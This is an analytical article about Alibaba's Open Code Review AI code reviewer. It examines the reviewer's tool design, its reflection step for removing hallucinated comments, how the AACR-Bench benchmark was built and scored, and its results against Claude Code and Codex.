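Li and colleagues also cite SWE-agent as proof that well-designed tools improve an agent's work. SWE-agent's developers put great emphasis on special tools in 2024, but they write in the README for the SWE-bench team's *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* that much of this is no longer needed because models have become more capable. This newer agent has no tool except bash and solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified.

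*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports them for strong models. It compared the same models with a full set of tools and with bash alone. With bash alone, the large model Nemotron-3 550B had a success rate 3.6% higher on SWE-bench and 5.6% higher on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its costs fell by 53% and 30%, respectively.

The full set of tools raised a weaker Mistral model's success on SWE-bench by 23.2%. With only bash, the model ended 32.8% of its runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% with the full set. On Terminal-Bench, however, even this model did better with bash alone, so the best choice depended on the task as well as the model.

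The results are similar outside programming. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared five ways of giving agents access to tools for simulated office work. Bash scored higher than both options without a shell and was among the cheapest. Adding specialised tools to it brought no detectable gain.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) found smaller differences. Yang, Yu and Desell tested Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with bash only, and with a single tool that runs code. The agents succeeded about equally often in all three cases. The single tool was the cheapest, or statistically tied for cheapest, in three of the four combinations of agent and task. So restricting an agent can save money, but the single tool in this study was very powerful, almost the opposite of Alibaba's six narrow ones.

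None of these four sources tested code review, and GitHub's experience suggests that review differs from other programming work. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company replaced its AI reviewer's specialized tools with the general search and reading tools from its coding assistant. In tests, reviews then cost more and produced fewer useful comments. The agent browsed the repository widely, as it might before writing new code, when it should have started from the diff and looked for specific evidence.

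GitHub kept the general tools but rewrote the instructions to require the agent to form a question from the diff, search narrowly, and open a file only when it knew which lines it needed. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less, with no serious sign of lower quality. Similar instructions didn't produce the same gain in the general coding assistant. This supports Alibaba's view that a reviewer needs its own design, but suggests the instructions may matter more than the tools.

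CodeRabbit, a competing reviewer, also gives its agent more freedom. The agent writes shell scripts and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, according to The AI Engineer's *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*. The stages around the agent, including copying and building the code, are fixed. A company can therefore combine a predictable process with shell access.

The six tools are still a reasonable default for Open Code Review, because users bring their own models, including weak ones, and weak models seem to benefit most from ready-made tools. Tools that only read files also can't run a stranger's code on the reviewer's machine, whereas a shell needs a sandbox to be safe. But Li and colleagues did not test their agent with a shell, so the claim that withholding one makes reviews better or more consistent remains unproven. With the strongest models, the restriction may well do more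 harm than good.

### What still varies between reviews

A model generates text by sampling: it picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. Even when the program starts a review with the same file, rule and tools, the model can therefore make a different first search and end up writing different comments.

Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely token each time, which reduces the randomness but doesn't eliminate it. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) cites a study of 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's answers still varied at that setting. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that changes in the provider's systems are one possible cause. In an agent, each small difference can affect all the later rounds.

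A model's findings can vary widely between reviews of the same code. *SWR-Bench* (2025) had one model review the same set of changes five times, and only 27 of the problems it correctly identified appeared in all five runs. Even a problem that the model notices in 60% of its reviews has only about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of appearing in all five, so the other finds weren't necessarily lucky guesses. The researchers combined several reviews into one report, which costs more but can include problems that a single review would miss.

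Token use also varies between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements in which an agent's token use on the same task differed by up to 30 times. Open Code Review's limits should prevent the most extreme cases, since they stop a SubAgent from running indefinitely.

Agents built on language models are inherently non-deterministic, as Li and colleagues accept in their section on the study's limits, where they say that their design mitigates this. That contradicts their discussion, which describes non-determinism in tasks like code review as "a design failure that can be engineered away". A team that runs the tool twice on the same pull request should expect the same files and rules, but probably not the same comments.

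### Comments on one file only

Each SubAgent has strict instructions to review only its own file. It can read other files for evidence, but it may not comment on problems it finds there. Otherwise, several SubAgents could report the same fault in a shared file, and the user would have to sort out the duplicates.

In the discount example, the instruction does little harm. The agent can attach its comment to the changed `return` line and mention `InvoiceBuilder.java` in the text. The programmer may make the repair elsewhere, but the comment is next to the change that caused the problem.

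Two changes that are each acceptable but don't fit together are more of a problem. Suppose `DiscountService.java` starts returning discounts in euros instead of cents, and the same pull request changes `InvoiceBuilder.java`, which still divides the discount by 100. Either file could be wrong. Both SubAgents might report the mismatch, or each might treat it as a fault in the other's file and not report it.

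Some problems aren't confined to a single changed file. A programmer might add a field to the code but forget the script that adds it to the database. The missing script has no diff and therefore no SubAgent, so the review will catch the omission only if the SubAgent for another file checks for it. A pull request might also add nearly the same function to three files. Each copy is fine by itself, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the duplication.

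Bundling would help where it groups the right files, but a final pass over all the comments would help more. In June, css521 proposed two such steps for the command that reviews whole files. One would merge near-duplicate comments, and the other would summarize the whole project. The proposal didn't include either step for diff reviews, even though someone reviewing a pull request has to decide whether its changes work together.

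## How does it remove false comments?

After a SubAgent finishes with its file, Open Code Review checks the comments and deletes those the diff contradicts. Li and colleagues designed this reflection step to catch hallucinated comments, in which the model describes code that isn't there or a fault that doesn't exist.

The step makes a separate call to the same backend model that wrote the comments. The program sends the model the file's diff and the list of comments, but nothing that the SubAgent found in the rest of the repository.

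For each comment, the model first checks whether the diff contradicts the main factual claim. If the facts are right, it checks whether the comment misjudges the code. For example, a comment might be right that a loop starts at the second item but wrong that this is a bug, because the line above the loop handles the first item. The diff shows this, so the program deletes the comment.

The model can only choose comments to delete, and can't add or reword any. If the program can't parse the model's answer, it keeps all the comments, so a backend model that often gets the format wrong would filter out few of them.

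Alibaba does not list reflection among the parts of the process that delegation mode keeps.

### Which false comments does it catch?

Suppose a pull request adds these lines to `DiscountService.java`:

```java
if (customer == null) {
    return 0;
}
return customer.getDiscount();
```

The SubAgent submits three comments, all false. According to one, the last line will crash when `customer` is null because nothing checks for null. The diff contains that check, so the reflection step should delete the comment.

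Another comment claims that `InvoiceBuilder.java` adds the discount to the price. The file subtracts it, but the SubAgent misread the line. The diff of `DiscountService.java` doesn't show what `InvoiceBuilder.java` does, so the comment stays.

The last comment says that `DiscountService.java` has no method for removing expired discounts. It has one, 200 lines further down, in a part the pull request didn't change. This comment stays too, because the model receives the diff but not the complete file.

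Li and colleagues call comments that the diff contradicts the most damaging type of hallucination. These comments may do the most damage to trust, since a tool that misses a check on the line above looks careless, but they are also the easiest for a programmer to dismiss, because the evidence is right beside them. The claim about `InvoiceBuilder.java` is harder to disprove because the programmer has to open another file and work out what it does. The reflection step doesn't help with that.

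### Contradicted or only unsupported?

Li and colleagues describe the step as falsification instead of verification. It removes a comment only if the evidence contradicts it, so it keeps comments when the evidence is inconclusive, which verification would remove.

*MEvince* (2026), a system that identifies attack techniques in malware reports, shows the difference. In one case, its language model concluded that attackers had sent stolen data over an alternative protocol, but the sentence it cited didn't specify a protocol. The system's verifier rejected the conclusion for lack of support. A falsifying check would have kept the conclusion because the sentence didn't contradict it.

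Open Code Review needs the more lenient test because it gives the model so little evidence in the reflection step. The SubAgent can open other files, and its most valuable finding may be a comment about a caller in one of them. If the reflection step required support from the diff, it would delete nearly every such comment, whether true or false.

It is not always clear whether a diff contradicts a comment or only fails to support it. *HalluJudge* (2026), which proposes a way to detect hallucinated review comments, gives the example of a comment that warns of SQL injection in a change unrelated to database queries. The diff contradicts the comment if it says that a changed line builds a query. But if the comment says that the changed value ends up in a query somewhere else, the diff can't settle the question, so the comment should stay. The program relies on the model to tell these cases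 apart, and a model could easily treat missing evidence as evidence against the comment.

### Why give the model less information?

Li and colleagues argue that a model that rereads its own work with the same context tends to confirm it. They contrast their step with two methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes about a failed attempt and uses them in the next one.

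AI code reviewers can use the same idea. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of review agents, includes a Reflexion-style prompt with the question "What Bugs Did You Miss?" and an instruction to write a complete new list, improving the old comments and adding any new ones. Unlike Alibaba's step, this can find more problems, but it also gives the model another chance to invent some.

Two small experiments partly support the reasoning. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, and had a model review them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not a statistically significant difference from the fresh session. Repeating the review therefore seems to have lowered the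 score more than staying in the original session did.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers from other developers on the same material. Some saw the original request and some saw only the finished work. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points for two weaker models and lowered it by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4, the strongest. Song did not test whether these differences were significant, but they give little reason to expect a strong model to judge better without the request.

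Li and colleagues also suggest that the information given to the checker may matter more than whether it is a different model. They didn't try a different model in the reflection step, so they have no comparison to support this. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by another found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. This favours using a different model, although that model may have been better at the task. In both experiments the models looked for errors in a piece of work, whereas the reflection step judges existing comments, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

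The argument about confirmation also doesn't explain why Open Code Review withholds the code the SubAgent read. Withholding the SubAgent's reasoning makes sense if the model might otherwise repeat its own mistake. But a fresh call that included the relevant lines of `InvoiceBuilder.java`, without the SubAgent's interpretation, could have rejected the false comment about the caller. Including the code would use more tokens, which may be the better reason for sending only the diff.

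### Other ways to check a comment

Competing products filter comments differently. Anthropic's *Code Review* has several agents look for problems and then checks their findings "against actual code behavior". It is a hosted service, separate from the local `/code-review` command that Li and colleagues tested. Qodo's *Self-reflection* shows the model all of its suggestions again and has it score each from 0 to 10, with a reason. It deletes suggestions that score 0, and users can set a higher threshold. Teams can therefore adjust how many doubtful comments they see, whereas Alibaba's step makes a yes-or-no decision.

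A program can also check some claims without using a model. Li and colleagues cite RepoAudit, a 2025 system that uses program analysis to check its agent's findings. Such analysis can establish, for example, whether a null value can reach a certain line. Li and colleagues object that it covers only a narrow range of facts. It can't determine whether a name is misleading or a design is hard to maintain.

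Another option is to run the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this on models that judged whether programs met their requirements. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, a filter ran both versions on a set of tests and revised the verdict based on the results. The share of correct programs that the model rejected fell from 70.8% to 23.2% in one comparison and from 20.0% to 12.5% in another.

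Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it requires suitable tests and a safe place to run them. Open Code Review is designed to work without either. Tests also wouldn't help check many review comments, such as a complaint about duplicated code.

### When does deleting comments help?

Li and colleagues claim that the reflection step improves precision while preserving recall. Deleting comments can't raise recall, and it lowers recall whenever it removes the only comment that identifies a real problem. Li and colleagues are right that the step can't introduce new false comments. But precision is the share of comments that are true, so it falls if the step deletes a larger share of the true comments than of the false ones.

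Suppose a tool posts *N* comments on code with *G* real problems, and *T* of the comments are true, each identifying a different problem. Its precision is *T*/*N*, its recall is *T*/*G*, and its F1 is 2*T*/(*N* + *G*). A filter that deletes some of the comments raises precision only if the share of true comments among those deleted is below *T*/*N*, the original precision. It raises F1 only if that share is below *T*/(*N* + *G*), half the original F1. If a tool's F1 is 25%, the filter raises it only if fewer than one in eight of the deleted comments are true.

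Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *ConceptRM* that meeting that standard is difficult. Five of them also wrote the Open Code Review paper. They had senior engineers label 1,000 AI review comments on public GitHub projects, half good and half bad, and asked language models to decide from the diff and the comment which to delete. They also trained a small Qwen model for the task, using feedback from developers at a large internet company.

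The table gives the results for four of the filters. The last three columns apply each filter's deletion rates to an invented set of 2,000 comments on code with 2,000 real problems. In this set, 500 of the comments each identify a different problem.

| Filter | Bad comments deleted | Good comments deleted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
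| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 71.0% | 46.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.4% | 36.8% | 23.2% | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 30.6% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 42.4% | 9.6% | 34.3% | 22.6% | 27.3% |

Claude raised precision the most, but it deleted nearly half of the good comments. DeepSeek deleted good comments more often than bad ones, which lowered precision. Training let the Qwen model delete many more bad comments while losing about the same number of good ones.

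These rates probably exaggerate the risk for Open Code Review. Yu and colleagues asked for a judgement of overall quality, and they counted trivial suggestions that weren't worth the effort as bad comments. The reflection step has a narrower task, so it should delete fewer comments of both kinds. The models are also no longer the strongest available.

Still, the results show that a filter depends heavily on its model, and users of Open Code Review choose their own. Yu and colleagues also wrote that ordinary self-reflection often fails to detect hallucinations in a single turn because the model is overconfident. The reflection step is a single turn by the user's model, though the model doesn't see the context that Li and colleagues blame for the problem.

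### The missing measurement

The developers' August paper doesn't compare results with the reflection step on and off, so it doesn't test the claim about precision and recall. In the November README, Alibaba says that its positioning and reflection modules "systematically improve" the accuracy of comments, but gives no figures for the effect of either.

Li and colleagues instead point to the tool's overall precision of 25% to 38%, and credit the step for the tool's advantage over Claude Code. But the two tools also differ in their instructions, their search tools and how they divide the work, and any of these could affect precision. Codex had precision of about 28%, within the same range. The overall figure also means that most of the comments left after the step matched nothing in the ground truth.

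Tests in other fields have isolated the effect of a checking step. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested an AI auditor of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) with and without its verifier. With Claude-Haiku-4.5, the verifier raised precision from 13.84% to 50.88%. But with every model tested, the auditor found more of the real flaws without the verifier.

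The gain was much smaller in *MEvince*. Its verifier removed 25 false findings and three true ones, which raised precision from 36.6% to 38.4% and F1 only from 30.6% to 31.0%. In both systems, the checking step raised precision but lowered recall. Neither system reviews pull requests, and *MEvince* rejects findings for lack of support, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to Open Code Review.

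Sun et al. (2025) describe a code reviewer at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that also filters its comments after detecting issues. The system as a whole reached 75.0% precision, but that figure doesn't measure how much the filter contributed.

Open Code Review, too, could remove a true comment. Suppose a diff checks that a stored value isn't null and then reads the value again. The SubAgent finds code in another file that can delete the value between the two steps, and correctly warns of a crash. The reflection step receives this warning and the diff. Its instructions are to keep the warning, because the danger comes from code outside the diff, but the model might mistakenly remove it because of the null check.

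The developers could easily measure such losses. Because the reflection step comes last, they could save each SubAgent's comments before it runs, then score the lists from before and after. Both lists would come from the same reviews, so random differences between runs wouldn't affect the comparison. A team using the tool could look for losses by reading a sample of the deleted comments, if its version keeps them. Alibaba's November README describes a viewer for replaying past reviews but doesn't say whether it shows deleted comments.

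## How was the test behind its results built, and what does it measure?

Li and colleagues tested Open Code Review on AACR-Bench, a public set of 200 pull requests with a list of accepted review comments. Researchers at Nanjing University built the benchmark with colleagues from Alibaba and Southern Cross University, and released it in January 2026, four months before Open Code Review came out. The tool being tested reviews each pull request, and a program counts how many of its comments match the list.

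*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in earlier test sets. Most took their correct answers directly from GitHub comments, where reviewers miss many problems and often write only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The sets that gave a tool access to the whole repository covered only Python.

### From 12,715 pull requests to 200

The researchers chose ten leading languages from a 2025 survey of programmers: JavaScript, Python, TypeScript, Java, C#, C++, C, PHP, Go and Rust. For each language, they picked five popular and active GitHub projects. Programmers opened 12,715 pull requests in these 50 projects between December 2024 and December 2025.

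An automatic filter kept 3,328 of them. To pass, a pull request had to meet these conditions:

- Its title and description were in English.
- It changed no more than 1,000 lines.
- Most of the change was in the project's main language.
- Reviewers had attached at least two comments to specific lines, and at least one comment had led to a change in the code.

The researchers then removed trivial changes by hand, which left 573. They drew 200 of these, with a mix of projects, purposes and sizes. Fifty-three of the 200 fix bugs and 44 add features. Seventy-seven change fewer than 100 lines, 89 change 100 to 499, and 34 change 500 to 999.

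Because of the last condition, every pull request in the set contains at least one problem that a reviewer found and the programmer fixed. The test therefore doesn't measure how a tool handles clean changes, where every comment is a false alarm. Suppose a tool posts four comments on every pull request, and one of the four is right whenever the code has a problem. Its precision would be 25% on a set like this one, but 12.5% for a team if half of its pull requests are clean.

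### Where the accepted comments came from

The list contains 1,505 comments, of which 391 come from the original human reviews and 1,114 from language models.

To extract the human comments, the researchers used a model to reduce each of 1,119 discussion threads to a short statement of the problem the participants had confirmed, if there was one. They checked 300 of the results and found 95% correct.

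Six models reviewed the same pull requests to find problems that the human reviewers had missed. The models were Claude-4.5-Sonnet, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, and they ran through two systems, Claude Code and what Zhang and colleagues call an "internal review system". Another Qwen model then removed duplicate comments by comparing those on the same section of a diff.

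More than 80 engineers, each with over two years' experience, judged the candidate comments. Two engineers who knew the programming language independently assessed whether each comment was correct, what type of problem it described, and how much code a reviewer would need to see to find that problem. A team of six experts settled disagreements between the two.

The README for Alibaba's *AACR-Bench* says the dataset has 2,145 comments, 640 more than the accepted list. It doesn't explain the difference, but it defines recall by the number of "valid" comments in the dataset, so the other 640 are probably candidates that the engineers rejected. That would be a rejection rate of about 30%, which suggests that they weren't simply approving all the models' comments.

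### What the list contains

| Grouped by | Category | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code needed | The changed section of the diff | 754 | 50.1% |
| Code needed | The whole file | 518 | 34.4% |
| Code needed | Other files or the pull request's description | 233 | 15.5% |
| Type | Code defect | 709 | 47.1% |
| Type | Maintainability and readability | 626 | 41.6% |
| Type | Performance | 117 | 7.8% |
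| Type | Security | 53 | 3.5% |

Half of the listed problems are visible in the diff alone, so a tool can do fairly well without searching the repository. Only 233 comments test whether a tool can follow a change into other files, which is the main reason to give a reviewer search tools.

One entry comes from Wave Terminal, an open-source program for typing commands:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
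| Pull request | wavetermdev/waveterm, number 1755 |
| File | `pkg/shellexec/shellexec.go` |
| Position | Line 324, in the new version of the code |
| Changed code | Adds a log message that reads `cmdOpts.SwapToken.Token` |
| Accepted comment | `SwapToken` could be nil, so check for that before reading `Token` |

Nil is Go's term for null, and the engineers accepted the comment as a correct warning that the program could crash.

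Other entries matter less. In FreeCAD, a program for technical drawing, a pull request added an empty function called `cleanup()`, and the accepted comment recommends deleting the function or explaining its purpose. SEM-F1 gives this comment the same weight as the warning about a crash, so a tool that concentrates on serious faults loses recall for every small improvement it leaves out.

### How the program matches comments

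A tool's comment counts as correct only if it matches an accepted comment in location and meaning, according to *AACR-Bench Harbor*, osolmaz's independent repackaging of the test. Both comments must be on the same file and the same side of the diff (the old or the new code), and their line ranges must overlap. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, then receives both comments with the diff section and decides whether they express the same concern.

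Suppose a tool posts three comments on the Wave Terminal change. The first is on line 324 and warns that `SwapToken` may be missing, so it matches. The second is on the same line and warns that the program writes a token to its log, where other people might read it. Unless the list also includes this problem, the comment counts as a false alarm, even if the warning is right. The third repeats the first warning but is attached to line 300, so it fails the line check, although a programmer would probably understand it.

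The line check is reasonable, since a misplaced comment wastes the reader's time. It also favors Open Code Review's method of finding line numbers by searching for quoted code. But matching an accepted comment's lines is much easier than matching its concern. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reviewed the pull requests using Claude Code in January, 32.6% of its comments overlapped an accepted comment's lines, but only 11.0% also matched its meaning, so the scores depend heavily on how the judge compares meanings.

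Because the judge's answers can vary, Li and colleagues ran it five times for each configuration and reported the average. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a consistent tendency, such as rejecting comments that combine two problems. Zhang and colleagues report how accurately their models classified pull requests and summarised discussions, but give no accuracy figure for the judge. The judge may also favour familiar wording, which *CR-Bench-v2* mentions as a risk when the judge and the writer of the reference comments belong to the same model family. Qwen3-Coder wrote some of the candidates here, though five models from other families did too.

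The program adds up the matches from all pull requests before it calculates precision and recall, so a pull request with many accepted comments affects the scores more. If a tool finds both listed problems in one pull request and three of 18 in another, its recall is 5/20, or 25%. Averaging the two pull requests' recall would give 58%.

### The January experiment

Zhang and colleagues used the set to compare four ways of reviewing code with each of five models. In the simplest, the model received a prompt with one section of the diff and the pull request's title and description. Two other methods added three pieces of code from the repository. One, BM25, chose pieces that shared words with the diff, and the other used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the fourth, the model worked as an agent in Claude Code and looked up code itself.

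The table compares the plain prompt with Claude Code.

| Model | Plain prompt: precision | Plain prompt: recall | Plain prompt: F1 | Claude Code: precision | Claude Code: recall | Claude Code: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 8.7% | 42.9% | 14.5% | 39.9% | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.6% | 36.5% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.3% | 27.6% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
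| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 47.1% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.4% | 27.4% | 14.0% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Claude-4.5-Sonnet has nearly the same F1 with the plain prompt as in Claude Code, but its percentages correspond to about 7,400 comments with the plain prompt and 380 in Claude Code. With the plain prompt, a programmer would have to read about 37 comments on each pull request to find three that match the list. In Claude Code, there would be about two comments per pull request, and on average fewer than one would match.

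The other four models lost much more recall in Claude Code than they gained in precision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents focus so much on the code they look up that they miss obvious problems in the diff. The instructions are a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. The plain prompt called for comments on maintainability and readability, a category that makes up 42% of the list. The Claude Code instructions excluded style preferences, general quality concerns and anything the model wasn't certain about.

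The ban on style comments can't fully explain the fall in recall, because Claude-4.5-Sonnet's recall on code defects also fell, from 46.4% to 17.1%. The demand for certainty could explain that, but the experiment didn't test the same instructions with and without an agent. Li and colleagues used Claude Code's built-in review command for the August comparison, so the January scores are a poor guide to how Claude Code performed there.

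Claude-4.5-Sonnet may also have had an advantage in January because it had already reviewed these pull requests in Claude Code when the researchers built the list. Any accepted comment that it repeated would count as a match. But the same was true of the other four models, and none of them had precision above 16% in Claude Code.

### Did retrieving code help?

Zhang and colleagues report that BM25 reduced Claude-4.5-Sonnet's F1 from 14.5% to 10.0% and raised DeepSeek's from 9.7% to 15.6%. They conclude that the best way to retrieve code depends on the model, but their detailed results contradict this.

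With BM25, Claude matched 46.68% of the 754 comments that need only the diff, 41.31% of the 518 that need the file, and 38.63% of the 233 that need more than the file. That adds up to 656 comments, or a recall of 43.6%. But the main table lists a recall of 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The same calculation for the other models shows that every model's BM25 results are in another model's row of the main table.

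With the rows corrected, BM25 gives an F1 of 14.6% for Claude, 10.0% for DeepSeek, 15.6% for GLM, 11.7% for GPT-5.2 and 14.7% for Qwen. Adding three pieces of code chosen automatically by BM25 or embeddings changed each model's F1 by less than one percentage point compared with the plain prompt. The conclusion that different models need different methods therefore probably comes from a labelling error.

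The results for problems that need code from other files are also strange. With the plain prompt, Claude matched 38.6% of them without seeing any other file. In Claude Code, where it could open the whole repository, it matched only 13.8%. Some of these problems need only the pull request's description, which the plain prompt included. The judge also checks whether two comments express the same concern, not whether the tool had evidence for it. A model that comments on nearly everything will sometimes guess correctly that a change breaks code elsewhere, so a match doesn't prove that the tool traced the problem.

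Scores also varied by language. In Claude Code, Claude's F1 was 24.7% on Python and 8.1% on TypeScript. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the amount of training data in each language. But the set averages only 20 pull requests per language, from five projects, so one unusual project could produce a large gap.

### How many valid comments are missing?

Of the 1,505 accepted comments, 1,027 were each found by only one model, 107 by two, 11 by three, and none by four or more. The other 360 came only from human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues take this low overlap as a reason to use several models. It also suggests that a seventh model would have added many more valid comments.

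The overlap between people and models is even smaller. The six models together found 31 of the 391 human comments, or 8%, and the other 360 came only from people.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then make a second catch and count the marked ones. If the two catches are independent, the population is about the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals caught twice. Here that gives 391 × 1,145 / 31, or roughly 14,400 problems, about 72 per pull request.

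That estimate is surely too high. People and models find different kinds of problems, so their findings overlap less than they would by chance. The models also left out problems they could have reported when the researchers built the list. In January, GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt matched 47% of the list, so a single model can report many problems that it had previously left out. But even if the true number were only a quarter of the estimate, or 3,600, the list would contain just 42% of the problems, and a perfect reviewer who reported all of them would have a precision of 42%.

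One of the paper's examples of a wrong comment appears to be correct. In a pull request to RAGFlow, an open-source search system, a programmer used `ty.lower().find("cha")` to check whether a database column holds text. Claude commented that the check doesn't work. In Python, `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing, and −1 counts as true, so the check succeeds for a column of whole numbers as well as for one of text. It fails only if the column type begins with "cha". Zhang and colleagues marked the comment as incorrect and said the agent had invented a problem it couldn't verify. Claude was right about how the code behaves, though it may have been unsure of the consequences.

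Li and colleagues argue that three rounds of checking by more than 80 engineers make it much less likely that problems are missing from the list. This argument is weak because the engineers judged comments that others had written, which protects well against wrong entries but doesn't add missing ones. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious and call a complete list "a formidable challenge".

All precision figures measured on AACR-Bench are therefore probably too low. A tool with a measured precision of 30% is probably wrong in fewer than 70% of its comments. The error may also be larger for newer models. None of the six models in the August comparison wrote the candidates, and a stronger model's measured precision falls when it finds a problem nobody had noticed before.

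### Does the list favour Open Code Review?

A tool has an advantage if the list contains many of its own earlier comments, or those of a closely related tool, so it matters what the "internal review system" is.

The internal system may well have been the forerunner of Open Code Review. Alibaba calls that forerunner its official internal review assistant, and its engineers were already using it when the researchers built the list. The two papers also have five authors in common: Zhengfeng Li and Boge Wang of Alibaba, and Lei Zhang, Zhengqi Zhuang and Guoping Rong of Nanjing University. Li is the first author of the paper on the tool, and Zhang is the first author of the paper on the test. But neither paper identifies the internal system, and it could have been a separate research prototype.

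If it was Open Code Review's forerunner, the list probably contains more of the problems that Open Code Review tends to notice, which would raise its scores. Claude Code would have a similar advantage because it supplied candidates too. How this would affect a comparison between the two depends on how many accepted comments came from each, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. Codex supplied no candidates, so its scores would probably be too low compared with both.

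If the internal system was unrelated, only Claude Code would have the advantage, and the test would understate Open Code Review's lead over Claude Code. So how the researchers built the list doesn't automatically favour Alibaba's tool, except perhaps against Codex.

Li and colleagues argue that comparisons between tools remain valid because the same matcher evaluated all of them. That holds if errors affect every tool equally, but using the same matcher doesn't correct for a list that suits one tool better than another.

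The shared authorship also means that the developers had the test's answers while they were working on the tool. They could have adjusted the tool's instructions and rules to suit the 200 pull requests, even unintentionally. Developers commonly build their own test when no suitable one exists, and they can reduce this risk by using a separate set of pull requests only for the final test. Li and colleagues don't describe such a set.

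Outsiders can check some of this because the data are public, and Alibaba includes a program that runs Open Code Review, Claude Code and Codex on them. The data show which model wrote each comment, but the published format has no field for which of the two systems the model used. A better check would be to calculate recall on the 391 human comments alone, since neither system produced them. This requires no new labelling because the data already mark which comments came from AI.

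The full test may become harder to repeat over time. osolmaz selected 59 of its pull requests for a separate study and found that some of the original code was no longer on GitHub. An archive still had four of the deleted versions, but two pull requests, one from Keycloak and one from Node.js, were missing from every public archive osolmaz checked.

The test's pull requests date from 2025 and its published answers from January 2026, so newer models may have seen both during training. This should affect tools that use the same model about equally, but it makes scores from different models harder to compare.

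### Very large changes

AACR-Bench has no pull request with more than 1,000 changed lines, so it is a poor test of Alibaba's first complaint about general-purpose agents, which is that they skip files in large changes. Zhang and colleagues set the limit because Google's guidelines treat anything larger as too big to review effectively. Those guidelines are sensible for human reviewers, but a team may want an automatic reviewer for the larger changes that nobody has time to read.

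The number of changed files also matters, because an agent has more opportunity to skip files in a 300-line change spread over 60 files than in a 900-line change to two. Zhang and colleagues group the pull requests by changed lines but don't report how many files each one changes. A direct test of Alibaba's complaint would need pull requests with dozens of changed files, known problems in many of those files, and a record of which files each tool opened.

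## Does it review better than Claude Code and Codex?

On AACR-Bench, Open Code Review had a higher SEM-F1 than Claude Code with all five models that both tools used, and a higher one than Codex with the one model they shared. It beat Claude Code by posting far fewer comments, a much larger share of which matched one of the benchmark's listed problems, though it found fewer of those problems overall. It beat Codex mainly by finding more of the listed problems.

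### The August comparison

Li and colleagues ran Open Code Review 1.3.1 with its default rules, Claude Code 2.1.169 with its `/code-review` command, and Codex 0.140.0 with its `/review` command. Both tools in each pair used the same model and sampling settings. Tokens and times in the table are averages per pull request.

| Model | Tool | Matches / comments | Precision | Recall | SEM-F1 | Tokens | Time |
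|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.6-Opus | Open Code Review | 301 / 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 385,000 | 1 min 23 s |
| Claude-4.6-Opus | Claude Code | 435 / 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% | 5,664,000 | 13 min 6 s |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Open Code Review | 276 / 1,096 | 25.2% | 18.3% | 21.2% | 625,000 | 4 min 41 s |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 351 / 4,260 | 8.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% | 5,153,000 | 8 min 6 s |
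| GLM-5.1 | Open Code Review | 237 / 820 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 743,000 | 4 min 11 s |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 313 / 3,742 | 8.4% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 4,038,000 | 14 min 10 s |
| Deepseek-V4-Pro | Open Code Review | 191 / 624 | 30.6% | 12.7% | 17.9% | 394,000 | 6 min 28 s |
| Deepseek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 243 / 2,945 | 8.3% | 16.1% | 10.9% | 5,450,000 | 14 min 24 s |
| Claude-4.8-Opus | Open Code Review | 176 / 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 352,000 | 1 min 6 s |
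| Claude-4.8-Opus | Claude Code | 191 / 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 2,062,000 | 5 min 38 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Open Code Review | 234 / 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% | 422,000 | 2 min 51 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 74 / 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 525,000 | 2 min 58 s |

Open Code Review's lowest SEM-F1, 17.9%, is above Claude Code's highest, 14.1%. Its recall is below Claude Code's in all five pairs.

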